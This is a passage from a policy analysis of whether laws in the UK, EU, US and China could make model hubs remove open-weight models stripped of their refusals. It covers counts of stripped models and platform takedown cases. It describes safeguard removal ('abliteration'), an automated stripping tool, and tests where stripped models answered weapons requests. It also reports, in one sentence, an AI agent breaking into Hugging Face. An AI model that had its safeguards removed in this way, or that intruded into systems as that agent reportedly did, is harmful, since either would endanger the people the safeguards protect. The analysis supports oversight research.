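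That power applies to internet services that can generate content. A hub with a page for trying out models could qualify, because only part of the service needs to be able to generate content. A site that only offers downloads probably wouldn't qualify, nor would a copy of Heron running on somebody's laptop. Regulations could therefore cover some terrorist weapons assistance on the hub, but Parliament would probably have to legislate again to cover downloads.

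### European Union: removal on notice

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to hosting services generally since February 2024. A host isn't liable for illegal content that it doesn't know about, but it must act quickly once it does. It must give people a way to report content, and a precise report can be enough to count as knowledge if the illegality is clear without detailed legal analysis. When a host removes or restricts something, it must tell the uploader why. EU governments can't impose a general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store.

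The Act defines "illegal content" as content that breaks some other EU or national law, so the notice system could handle weapons models as soon as another law banned them. A partial ban already exists for cyberattacks. A 2013 directive requires member states to criminalise the intentional distribution of programs designed or adapted primarily for certain computer crimes, if the distributor intends people to use them for those crimes. A model sold as a tool for breaking into company networks might meet this test, but one described as "Heron with fewer refusals, for research and fiction" almost certainly would not.

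The rule against general monitoring would complicate any duty to screen every upload, but it allows narrower orders. In a 2019 case against Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to order a host to remove posts identical or equivalent to an unlawful one, provided that the host didn't have to make an independent assessment. Identical copies of a banned model would fit this test, but compressed or merged versions might not, because recognising them may take more judgement than the court would accept.

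EU rules on terrorist content are faster and more specific. Under an EU regulation, national authorities can order a platform to remove an item within one hour. The Council of the EU's *Terrorist content online* puts the maximum penalty for systematic breaches at 4% of turnover. The *TCO Guide* from Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps platforms deal with terrorist material, notes that the regulation applies to platforms of every size, so being small would not exempt a model hub.

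The regulation covers material similar to what a weapons ban would cover. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) says the definition of terrorist content includes instruction on making or using explosives, firearms, other weapons and "noxious or hazardous substances". Tech Against Terrorism's *2a. Definition of terrorist content* quotes wording that also mentions chemical materials. However, the instructions must have a terrorist purpose, which raises the same difficulty about motive as in Australia.

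A second problem is whether a model counts as content that "provides instruction". The European Parliament's *New rules adopted for quick and smooth removal of terrorist content online* gives texts, images, sound recordings and videos as examples. A file of weights is none of these, and it provides no instructions until someone runs it and asks a question. The one-hour order would apply to a bomb manual or a dataset of poison recipes on a hub, but probably not to a model unless the law were amended to expressly include software that can produce such instructions.

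Albus's *Eyes Shut, Fingers Crossed* describes the regulation as the first EU instrument to impose binding rules on hosts for moderating illegal content. A weapons law could borrow several of its features, including a named authority in each country, a deadline and a penalty. But the one-hour deadline leaves very little time to evaluate a model, so an authority would have to finish its tests before sending the order, and people could keep downloading the model in the meantime.

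### Why stripping a model rarely triggers the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the EU law that deals most directly with dangerous models. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which the Act's introductory text says can include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A provider is roughly whoever develops a model and puts it on the market.

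Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. Guidelines published by the European Commission in July 2025 set an indicative threshold for this, which is met when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. By a rough calculation, removing a model's safeguards uses far less than that.

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight for each token, a token being a short piece of text. Suppose Heron has 70 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The total is

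6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. By the same formula, removing Heron's safeguards by training it on 10 million more tokens would take 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 500,000 times less than the threshold. Editing the weights directly generally takes even less computing.

The compute threshold works badly here because removing safeguards takes little compute, though it sensibly spares people who make small changes, most of which are harmless. The guidelines also treat the person who develops and uploads a model as its provider, so the hub doesn't become one just by hosting it. As written, the Act can therefore make Heron's developer consider weapons risks before release, but it usually doesn't cover the hub or the person who removes Heron's safeguards. The Commission could adopt a different test for modifiers, such as whether they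 removed safeguards. A duty on hubs would probably require new legislation.

### United States: hosts, crimes and free speech

American law gives hubs more protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. A person injured in an attack would therefore struggle to sue Hugging Face for hosting another user's model. Section 230 also protects services that in good faith remove material they consider objectionable, so it wouldn't stop a hub from voluntarily taking down stripped models.

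The protection doesn't extend to federal crimes. One federal law makes it a crime to teach or distribute information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the person intends it to help with a violent federal crime, or knows that a particular recipient plans one. An uploader who gave a model to someone they knew was planning such a crime could be guilty, but a hub that hosts millions of models and doesn't know what its users are planning would very rarely meet either condition.

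Congress could create a separate crime or change Section 230, as it did in 2018 to allow more cases over sex trafficking. But the First Amendment's protection of free speech would still apply. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the government could regulate what the program did.

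Whether model weights are speech is unsettled. One argument for protecting them is that they produce language and that researchers publish them to share their work. The opposing argument is that nobody reads billions of numbers to learn an idea, and that running a model is more like operating a machine. *Corley* suggests that a law would have a better chance of being upheld if it applied to models that can do something dangerous, whatever opinions they express. A ban on all "uncensored" models would be much harder to defend, since many people use them for fiction, politics or jokes.

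Dangerous instructions don't have complete protection either. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. However, the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals, a concession that a hub would not make.

An order that stops publication in advance is especially hard to justify under the Constitution. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily blocked *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A rule requiring official approval before anyone uploads a model would face the same kind of constitutional challenge, and similar material might still be published elsewhere.

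### American export controls and the 48-hour rule

US export controls generally exclude software and technology already published without restrictions on further distribution, so they normally do not cover an open-weight model on a public hub. In January 2025 the Commerce Department adopted controls on the weights of some very powerful closed models but left out published weights. In May it announced that it would abandon these controls.

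The government has narrowed the exclusion before. Since 2020 it has controlled certain files for making guns, even when they are posted online, if they are ready to use in a 3D printer or machine tool. This is a useful precedent for weapons models because it treats a public file as controllable when the file works almost like part of the weapon. But such exceptions tend to be narrow. This one covers files that make a particular object, and would be hard to extend to a general model that can explain a virus but also has many harmless uses.

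As written, the export rules do not cover most open-weight models, but the government could extend them to models above some level of weapons ability. It would still have to defend that change against a free-speech claim. An export rule would also mainly concern foreign recipients, so a separate law would have to cover Americans who download a model within the United States.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act shows that Congress can impose a deadline on platforms. Since May 2026, covered sites have had to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The duty applies to the images, not the models that make them, and it starts when the person depicted complains. A dangerous biology model doesn't depict anyone who could complain, so Congress would have to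 change the Act fundamentally to cover weapons assistance.

### The 2026 proposals in Washington

*Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in August that the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI. It also reported that a Chinese open-weight model had helped contain an OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face. The incident is a good example for opponents of a ban, because it suggests that defenders may need capable models they can run themselves, sometimes at short notice.

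Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The government could use such a power to stop a developer from releasing Heron if tests showed it was too dangerous. But to cover Heron's derivatives, the law would also have to give hubs duties or treat everyone who modifies a model as a developer.

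Another bill, described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), would encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The warnings might steer companies away from some models, but someone looking for weapons advice could use them to choose a model.

Congress passed no binding AI safety law in September 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. Company leaders instead signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September. In December Reuters listed Nvidia, which has agreed to buy Hugging Face, among six companies that had promised under the accord to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Those auditors might eventually examine Hugging Face, but the promise doesn't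 require Hugging Face to remove any model.

### China: broad duties at home and an exemption for open releases

China requires much more of hosts than the United States does. Under its Cybersecurity Law, a network operator that finds users publishing prohibited information must stop it spreading, delete it, keep records and report it to the authorities. Services that offer software downloads have similar duties when they know a program contains prohibited information or malicious code. The Counter-Terrorism Law adds a duty to monitor for terrorist and extremist material and prevent its spread.

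These laws give Chinese authorities a strong basis for ordering ModelScope to remove a model promoted for terrorism or hacking. The same Cybersecurity Law forbids supplying programs specifically for attacking networks, and Chinese criminal law punishes serious cases. It is less certain whether a general model with its refusals removed counts as "prohibited information." Officials have wide discretion and no First Amendment constraints, so they could probably read the rules broadly. That would make enforcement easy to start but hard for another government to predict from the text of the laws.

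China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply more directly to what models produce. A company that offers AI-generated content to the public in mainland China must stop illegal output, correct the model and report the matter. The rules exempt developers who don't offer their service to the public there. A hub that runs a model for visitors might therefore have duties under the rules, but it is doubtful whether one that only offers downloads would. China's general content laws could cover many weapons cases, but a clear duty to screen downloadable models would need an amendment or new regulations.

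These rules do not ensure control over models that leave China. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The controls would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026).

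The draft might let officials examine a powerful new model before its developer releases it. The exemption would probably cover a stripped version of a model that is already public, unless the person who stripped it had added restricted technology. This resembles the American exclusion for published software. The two governments with the most direct power over the large hubs would thus both have export rules that mostly stop applying once a model is public, which is when other people can start stripping it. An agreement between them to control stripped models would have to change those rules or rely on domestic duties for hubs.

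## Counts of stripped models and of who copies them

In early 2026, a duty to remove stripped models from Hugging Face would have applied to about 12,000 repositories, according to an estimate in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a report by the AI security company 10a Labs. About two-thirds of those repositories contain compressed copies of other people's stripped models, so the number of distinct models is much smaller, probably a few thousand. Nobody knows the exact number, because uploaders write their own model descriptions and some write very little.

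### How researchers find stripped models

Researchers rely mostly on what uploaders write about their models, because running each model to see whether it refuses harmful requests would take too long. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, ruled out this kind of testing because a model takes at least ten minutes to install and Hugging Face already had 700,000 in June 2024. Installing them all on one machine would have taken 13 years.

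10a Labs searched for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything that 15 known producers had published. This gave 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 sorted them and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. The rest were 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and 178 malicious datasets. Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions against human judgements, so the error rate is unknown.

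Lin and colleagues also built a graph of which models and datasets derived from which, covering 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets. If a model's page doesn't mention safeguards but lists a training dataset full of toxic answers, the model probably has few safeguards. Starting from a small set of known examples, a neural network inferred the status of the other models and classed 11,598 as uncensored.

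They say they found these models among more than 700,000, but that was the size of the whole hub. Their graph contained only models they had already collected, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored", so dividing 11,598 by 700,000 doesn't show how common such models are.

The method classified about 99% of the known examples correctly, compared with 74% for keyword matching. But these examples were fairly easy, because the uncensored models came from a public directory and from pages tagged "uncensored", while the models with safeguards came from established organisations. The method would probably do worse on models whose makers had tried to hide that they were uncensored, and more makers would do so if platforms had a duty to remove such models.

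*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) used search terms and filtering rules to find 8,608 repositories belonging to 1,303 accounts. The terms included "roleplay", which picks up models for interactive fiction whether or not anyone has removed their refusals.

### Why the totals differ

Members of Congress are most likely to have heard a lower figure. NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre in Omaha funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, demonstrated stripped models to them in September. It put the number of "abliterated" models at more than 5,000, up from none in 2023, but did not explain how it had counted. In May, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) had reported over 6,000 on Hugging Face, compared with about 600 in 2024. The two figures aren't evidence of a decline, because "more than 5,000" is consistent with a count of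 6,000 or higher.

| Count | Data up to | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Text models without effective safeguards, and their copies | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Text models that match the search terms, and their copies | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Stripped models, copies, merges and datasets published since January 2024 | 12,360 |
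| NPR | May 2026 | "Abliterated" models | Over 6,000 |
| NCITE | September 2026 | "Abliterated" models | More than 5,000 |

Abliteration is only one way to strip a model, and it dates from 2024. People removed safeguards by other means before that, so NCITE's count of zero for 2023 doesn't mean there were no stripped models that year. Lin and colleagues found 42 new uncensored models from April 2023 alone.

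The two largest totals are close partly by coincidence. Lin and colleagues included models from as early as 2022. They also included some that never had safeguards to remove, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, and a rule against stripping wouldn't cover models like that. 10a Labs left out models from before 2024 but had eight more months of uploads to count.

Repository counts also include copies of the same model. Suppose someone strips a model and publishes it as a single file, and three redistributors each create a repository with six compressed versions. That makes one stripped model, four repositories and 19 files. A state reporting its removals to other governments could truthfully use any of these numbers, so an agreement would have to specify whether to count models, repositories or files.

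The studies' counts are closer when copies are excluded. Lin and colleagues classed 8,647 of their models as compressed, which leaves 2,951. 10a Labs found 3,471 originals, or about 4,000 with merges. Both counts omit models deleted before the search, models with innocuous names and no revealing history, and everything on ModelScope.

Hugging Face's own labels are little help in finding the rest. Lin and colleagues found that only 1,916 of their models, or 16.52%, had the tag "Not For All Audiences", which they took to mean that the hub had flagged the model for violating its content policy. But according to Hugging Face's instructions, anyone can propose the tag for a model's page, and the model's authors then accept it. The tag works more like an age warning, so 16.52% doesn't measure how often moderators act.

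### Who makes the models and who copies them

The accounts that strip models (producers) are mostly different from those that copy the stripped versions (redistributors). 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors on Hugging Face, and only 24% of the producers also redistributed. Of the producers, 61% had published a single stripped model, while 22 accounts had made 31% of all stripped models, not counting copies.

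Redistributors don't seem to coordinate with producers. They take whatever is public. The largest one runs a semi-automated service with a page where users can request conversions, and that page had attracted about 3,000 discussions. Other accounts can therefore post copies of a stripped model without its producer asking them to.

People strip models from both of the countries with the largest hubs. In 10a Labs' data, 57% of the repositories were derived from Western models, chiefly Meta's Llama, and 38% from Chinese ones, chiefly Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and has since stayed near half. 10a Labs attributes the rise to Qwen's wide availability and found no sign that producers prefer Chinese models as such. An agreement that bound only American or only Chinese developers would still leave producers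 many models to strip.

### What would remain without the three largest redistributors

Because copying is more concentrated than production, 10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply of stripped models. The three largest redistributors had made

2,905 + 936 + 364 = 4,205

of the 8,164 compressed copies, or 52%. (The second of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face.) If the hub removed all three accounts' copies, it would leave

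8,164 − 4,205 = 3,959

copies, about 1.14 for each of the 3,471 originals. Before the removal there were about 2.4. On these figures, even a drastic purge would leave more than one copy per original.

Redistributors copy some models far more than others, so the average is misleading. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each. The other 3,279 originals had about 6,400, an average of fewer than two, and many may have had none.

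As a smaller example, suppose ten stripped models have 24 copies between them, so the average is again 2.4. One popular model has 15 copies, three others have three each, and six have none. A hub then deletes the 12 copies made by the busiest redistributors, which are all nine copies of the three middling models and three copies of the popular one. The average still falls to 1.2 copies per model, but the popular model has all 12 remaining copies and the other nine models have none.

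The purge could therefore work much better for obscure models than you would expect from the figure of 1.14, and much worse for popular ones. To judge it, a government would need to know which originals have a copy outside the three accounts. The 3,471 originals would also still be on the hub, where any of the other thousand or so redistributors could copy them again.

Closing whole accounts would also remove a lot of harmless material. The third-largest redistributor had more than 26,000 models, so its 364 stripped copies made up about 1.4% of the total. 10a Labs gives 6%, perhaps because it divided by a smaller total. The account's owner claims to belong to the largest redistributor's team, so the three accounts may be two operations. That would make the supply look even more concentrated, but it could make it easier for the team to move its work between accounts.

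10a Labs is probably right that a hub would gain more by watching a few redistributors than by pursuing a thousand producers. It is less clear how long that advantage would last, because the redistributors' work is largely automatic and they may dominate only because nobody else has needed to do it.

### Production before and after automation

In late 2025 a program appeared on GitHub that automates stripping, which had previously required some expertise. 10a Labs found that producers published about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before the program's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. At these rates, more than two-fifths of the originals in the study came after the release.

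The program doesn't account for the whole increase. It produced 54% of new originals in early 2026, or about 180 a month if the monthly rate of 338 held. That leaves more than 150 a month from other methods, well above the old monthly total. People may have made some of those with the program without mentioning it, since a fifth of the originals have no information about technique. The earlier average is also a low baseline, because uploads were already growing during the period it covers and some older models were probably gone by the time 10a Labs looked.

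Automation also seems to have made people more likely to publish more than one model. About 49% of the program's users published just one, compared with 69–75% of those who used further training. The total number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

The program's creator counts over 3,500 modified versions with 13 million downloads, according to the law firm Akerman's summary of a May 2026 Financial Times investigation. 10a Labs' figures imply only about 800 originals made with the program by early March. Both figures could be right if the creator's total includes compressed copies, and two more months of uploads would account for some of the difference.

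For a hub, the main consequence is that more people who can't find a stripped Heron can now make one themselves.

### What download counts measure

Some of these models have high download counts, but one person can account for many downloads. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain files, including requests that only check a file's details. For the most common compressed format, it counts each file separately, so someone who fetches a repository with six sizes of Heron adds six downloads.

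*The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how people use open models, explains that download counts can overstate or understate use. Automated tests, bots and repeated requests inflate the counts, especially for small models. But a company can also download a model once and serve it to any number of customers from its own machines. The report still finds that Hugging Face downloads follow much the same trends as other usage data, so they are a reasonable guide to which models are popular.

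The company has better figures internally. Longpre and colleagues used its logs to count at most one download per user per day, which outside researchers can't do from the public totals. They also found that old software keeps downloading some pre-2023 models that hardly anyone still uses, so for some comparisons they counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

The choice of which models to count affects download totals even more. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model, or about 179 million in total. Their ten most downloaded models account for 85 million, nearly half of these, but several of the ten, including Mistral-7B-v0.1, are general-purpose models that nobody stripped. Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads across all 8,608 repositories, although figures were missing for about a tenth of them. One ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,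 had 38.4 million.

Downloads are highly concentrated too. In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts had 60.6% of them and 20 accounts had 85.8%. Compressed models made up 47.5% of repositories and a reported 10.1% of downloads. The download figure seems too low, because the largest redistributor, which repackages models, alone had 21.5% of downloads. It is therefore weak evidence that redistributors matter less than their number suggests. Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels, treated unlabeled models as uncompressed, and calls the results indicative.

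None of these figures shows who has a model or what they do with it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the difficulty of tracking the spread, use and effects of open-weight models among the main obstacles to managing their risks.

### Applications built on stripped models

Software projects give a rough idea of what people want the models for. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend a stripped model, and classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. It had no category for harmless projects, so a private diary assistant and a dubious scanning tool could both have counted as ambiguous.

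The malicious category is also broad, covering hacking, fraud, malware and content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards. General chatbots were the largest type of application, at 37%, and cybersecurity tools made up 16%. Only nine projects were dedicated malware generators. The 1,643 projects had an average of about seven stars (a star is roughly a user's bookmark), so most had attracted little attention.

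Lin and colleagues found a lower malicious share a year earlier. Two security professionals read 1,045 projects and found 229 that used uncensored models. They judged most of these benign and 14 (about 6%) malicious, all for sexual role-play or stories. Some of the gap between 6% and 25% may reflect real change, but the two teams used different search methods and definitions of "malicious".

The number of new applications began to grow faster in mid-2025, before automated stripping arrived. 10a Labs links this to models becoming easier to install, partly through Ollama's library. One family of stripped models was used in 30% of the applications, so most of the thousands of other stripped models seem to have had little influence on what developers built.

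### Whether any of these models would help a weapons maker

Researchers have confirmed that many of the models answer harmful requests. Sokhansanj sent 50 such requests to each of 20 modified models, which complied fully or partly 80.0% of the time, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. 10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the modified models, from an earlier draft. The 20 models were not a random sample, because the selection favoured large and recent ones. Many of the requests concerned disinformation, bias or breaches of Chinese and European rules.

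Lin and colleagues found a similar gap, 69.29% against 23.12%. They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so a rambling or useless reply could pass. Their uncensored models complied most often with requests for help with malware (89.05%) and least often with requests for adult content (39.76%).

The test most relevant to a weapons ban comes from Alice, a company that sells AI security. Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, reports that Alice stripped six models itself and gave them 110 requests, including some about chemical and biological weapons. The stripped models answered 96–100% of the requests. This is good evidence that stripping removes refusals in the areas a ban would cover, but it doesn't show that the answers were correct. A synthesis description can sound confident and have the chemistry wrong, and a novice might not notice until the attempt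 failed.

*Guardrails Under Test* (2026), from the US Military Academy's counterterrorism centre (CTC at West Point), notes that stripping can also reduce a model's performance, and that the results are uncertain for the largest models. Sokhansanj argues that models can be made compliant with little loss of ability, because only about 3% of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense. That figure doesn't show that the other responses were correct, since a coherent answer can still be wrong.

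The counts treat small and large models alike. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion weights, which is small enough to run on a good home computer. Models that size generally contain less knowledge than the largest open-weight ones. A few stripped copies of a very capable model could matter more to a weapons ban than all of these smaller models.

Lin and colleagues sorted uploaders' descriptions of the models into ten types of use. The descriptions of 3,446 models mentioned sexual or similar role-play, and those of 413 mentioned offensive cybersecurity. Chemical and biological weapons weren't among the ten types. That is weak reassurance, because a role-play model may answer questions about pathogens as readily as any other, and few uploaders would advertise that it did. The searches would also miss a biology model that never had refusals, because its uploader would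 have no reason to call it uncensored.

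## Records of what platforms have removed

Hugging Face removes some stripped models but seems not to have published how many or why. The public record consists of a few cases that journalists, academics and security researchers happened to notice. In most of these cases, someone outside the platform found the problem first. None of the cases concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

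### The GLM-5.3 removal of October 2026

The case closest to what a weapons ban would require came in early October 2026, when Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. GLM-5.3 is a Chinese open-weight model, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that it can build complete cyberattacks by itself. The uploader had put the words "abliterated for offensive cyber" in the model's name. Hugging Face has given no reason for the removal, and it is unclear who prompted it or how long the model had been up.

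In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had another stripped GLM-5.3 on the site, under a name that didn't mention attacks. The uploader claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. If both versions came from the same original by similar methods, they were probably about equally useful to an attacker, and the obvious difference between them was the name.

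But the name can't be the whole explanation, because other uploaders were openly advertising models for offensive cyber work at the same time. One said a GLM-5.3 derivative was built for that purpose and claimed that the model had written working ransomware. The hub did not remove that model, so it was not consistently removing models advertised for attacks.

More than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July, according to Stokel-Walker. Even if it had quietly removed a hundred others, that would be under 2% of the total.

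### The disappearance of Triangle104

A much larger removal involved Triangle104, the second-largest redistributor in 10a Labs' data, with 936 compressed copies of stripped models. Its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, which ran to early March 2026. The cause is not publicly known. Hugging Face may have closed the account, or the owner may have deleted it.

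It is at least as plausible that Triangle104's owner left voluntarily as that the hub removed the account. The account would have been an obvious target, because it picked out models whose names or descriptions contained words associated with stripping, and stripped models made up 74% of its output. But the largest redistributor had three times as many stripped copies, which made up 80% of its output, and 10a Labs doesn't report that this redistributor lost its account. A hub acting against redistributors would presumably have started with the largest one.

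The 74% figure implies that the account had about 1,265 models in total, so some 330 models that weren't stripped copies probably disappeared as well. If Hugging Face closed the account, it accepted the loss of a fair number of other models. If the owner closed it, the disappearance of the 936 copies isn't evidence of enforcement, although a government could easily include them in a count of unavailable models. 10a Labs reports that copies derived from the account's files are still in circulation.

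### Earlier removals on Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai

Hugging Face had no content policy when it had to decide its first well-known case. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher, created GPT-4chan by training an existing language model on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for far-right hatred. He had the model post there more than 30,000 times. In the summer of 2022, he also uploaded it to Hugging Face, where anyone could download it or try it in a browser.

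Many researchers objected. Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote on the model's discussion page that he didn't support the experiment. He offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that let people try or deploy it with a click. These changes would have made casual use harder while leaving the weights available. Staff eventually blocked all access to the model.

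Hugging Face's removal of Kilcher's model is the clearest case of a hub removing a language model partly because of what it writes. But Kilcher had also deliberately trained it on hateful posts and released it on unsuspecting people, so the decision doesn't show what Hugging Face would have done about an equally hateful model whose owner had drawn less attention. One user protested that "a model is a tool", which is still the main argument for continuing to host models stripped of their safeguards.

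Gorwa and Veale could reconstruct the dispute because Hugging Face's staff argued about it in public. Outsiders have much less to read about the October 2026 case.

The study also covers a Xi Jinping singing model that Hugging Face removed partly because of a software licence, which has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

GitHub has dealt with dangerous software for longer, and Gorwa and Veale trace that history through hacking tools and deepfake programs. In March 2021, a security researcher posted code on GitHub that exploited newly discovered flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the code within hours, saying that it had received reports about it and that attackers were actively exploiting the flaws. Critics pointed out that GitHub hosted plenty of attack code for other companies' products. A few months later, GitHub rewrote its rules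 to protect dual-use security research more explicitly.

The Exchange case shows that a hub can act quickly when the danger is specific and immediate. The code targeted one known set of flaws that many organisations had not yet fixed, and its purpose was obvious. Moderators rarely have facts this clear when they review a model whose safeguards have been removed.

In 2019, GitHub removed versions of DeepNude, a program that produced fake nude pictures of women. The company said at the time that it didn't proactively monitor what users posted but did investigate reports of abuse.

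Civitai, a hub for image generators, faced a larger version of the same problem. Much of what Gorwa and Veale describe there concerns sexual images of people who had not consented. In May 2025, Civitai banned all models of real people under pressure from payment companies and new laws. A hub that depends on card payments can evidently change its rules quickly when its payment provider objects. However, people soon uploaded many of the banned models to Hugging Face.

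### Removals after outsiders supplied addresses

One of the better-documented removals came after those models arrived on Hugging Face. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting thousands of models of real people, many of them clearly for making sexual images. The models were still up more than a week later, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article in Transformer, which covers AI policy. Transformer then sent the company the addresses of the models it had examined, and the company removed some of them. One of the models in the article had been on the site for almost five months.

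General publicity seems to have achieved little, but a list of addresses led to removals within a short time. This is understandable, since a moderator can check a list in an afternoon but has to search for the models when a report only mentions "thousands" of them. Hugging Face didn't remove everything on the list, however, or ban the uploaders responsible for much of the material. Transformer quickly found more such models from the same people.

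A Hugging Face spokeswoman said the company's team was "always working on identifying content" that broke its guidelines, including content that people reported. She didn't answer when Transformer asked whether the company was searching for these models itself or waiting for others to find them.

Hugging Face runs automated searches for malicious code, but outsiders have found dangerous files there too. OODA Loop's *Hackers have uploaded thousands of malicious files to Hugging Face repository* describes a model falsely labeled as coming from the genetic testing company 23andMe. It contained code that searched users' computers for passwords to Amazon's cloud service. People had downloaded it thousands of times before anyone spotted it, and Hugging Face deleted it after a warning.

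The most recent case involved stripped models, though Hugging Face didn't remove them for that reason. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an independent researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public models on the site on 26 November and found five malicious ones. One account had uploaded two "uncensored" models on 22 and 24 November with a hidden program that would give an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. The researcher published the findings on 27 November, and Hugging Face had disabled all five models by the next day. By then people had downloaded them 2,428 times, and a copy of one was still available from Ollama.

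A single researcher could check every public model on the hub for a particular kind of hidden program, and the hub acted on the results almost immediately. This case suited screening because a hidden Windows program has no legitimate use in a model file for a moderator to weigh, and nobody has to run the model to find it. The two uploads would probably have stayed up if they had been ordinary stripped models without the hidden programs.

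### An outside audit of image tools

Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tried to find out how much prohibited material a hub misses, which individual cases don't show. *Unmoderated by Design*, their audit for AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates online platforms, covers one kind of harm: sexual images of people who haven't consented. They mainly examined Hugging Face's "Spaces", demonstrations that let visitors run a model in a browser without downloading it.

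The researchers first looked for safeguards. On 25 June 2026 they collected up to 100 of the most popular Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task, and used a language model to read the code of those that produced images or video. Of the nearly 500 Spaces in this sample, only 3%, or about 15, checked their output for explicit material, and none checked the user's request or picture. Most of those 15 used a filter that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion, which suggests that adding a filter isn't especially difficult.

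Bouchaud and Semenzin next tested the nine models behind the highest-ranked image editors. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain request to show that person topless. Seven models produced the image. The researchers didn't try to trick the models, so this is strong evidence that people could get such images from popular tools without any skill.

Finally, they set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 distinct requests, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7%, or about 53, concerned a minor.

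The 73% is doubtful as a lower bound, though Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because they hadn't advertised their Spaces as sexual. They recorded no accounts, to protect privacy, so a few people who reworded their requests after each error could have produced a large share of the total. A language model also did most of the sorting, and humans checked only a sample. The figure is still high enough to show that misuse of these tools is common.

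The first test would have missed a central filter run by Hugging Face, because such a filter wouldn't appear in the code of each Space. In the experiment, though, more than a thousand requests reached the researchers, many of them explicit, so any central filter let a great deal through.

These results are discouraging for a weapons ban, because policing these images should be one of a hub's easier jobs. The content policy clearly prohibits them, a moderator can recognise one at a glance, and the Spaces run on Hugging Face's infrastructure. None of this is true of a downloaded language model that explains how to culture a pathogen. However, far more people seek such images than seek weapons, and a hub might try harder if governments had made weapons assistance a priority.

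Hugging Face received the findings before publication. Senator Maggie Hassan described its response in a letter of 30 July, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). According to her letter, the company admitted a "gap" in developers' use of safeguards and said that filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole platform wasn't technically possible. That may be true, since each Space runs whatever code its author has written. But Hugging Face could remove the worst Spaces, or require a filter on popular image editors, without building a platform-wide system.

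### What the hubs publish about removals

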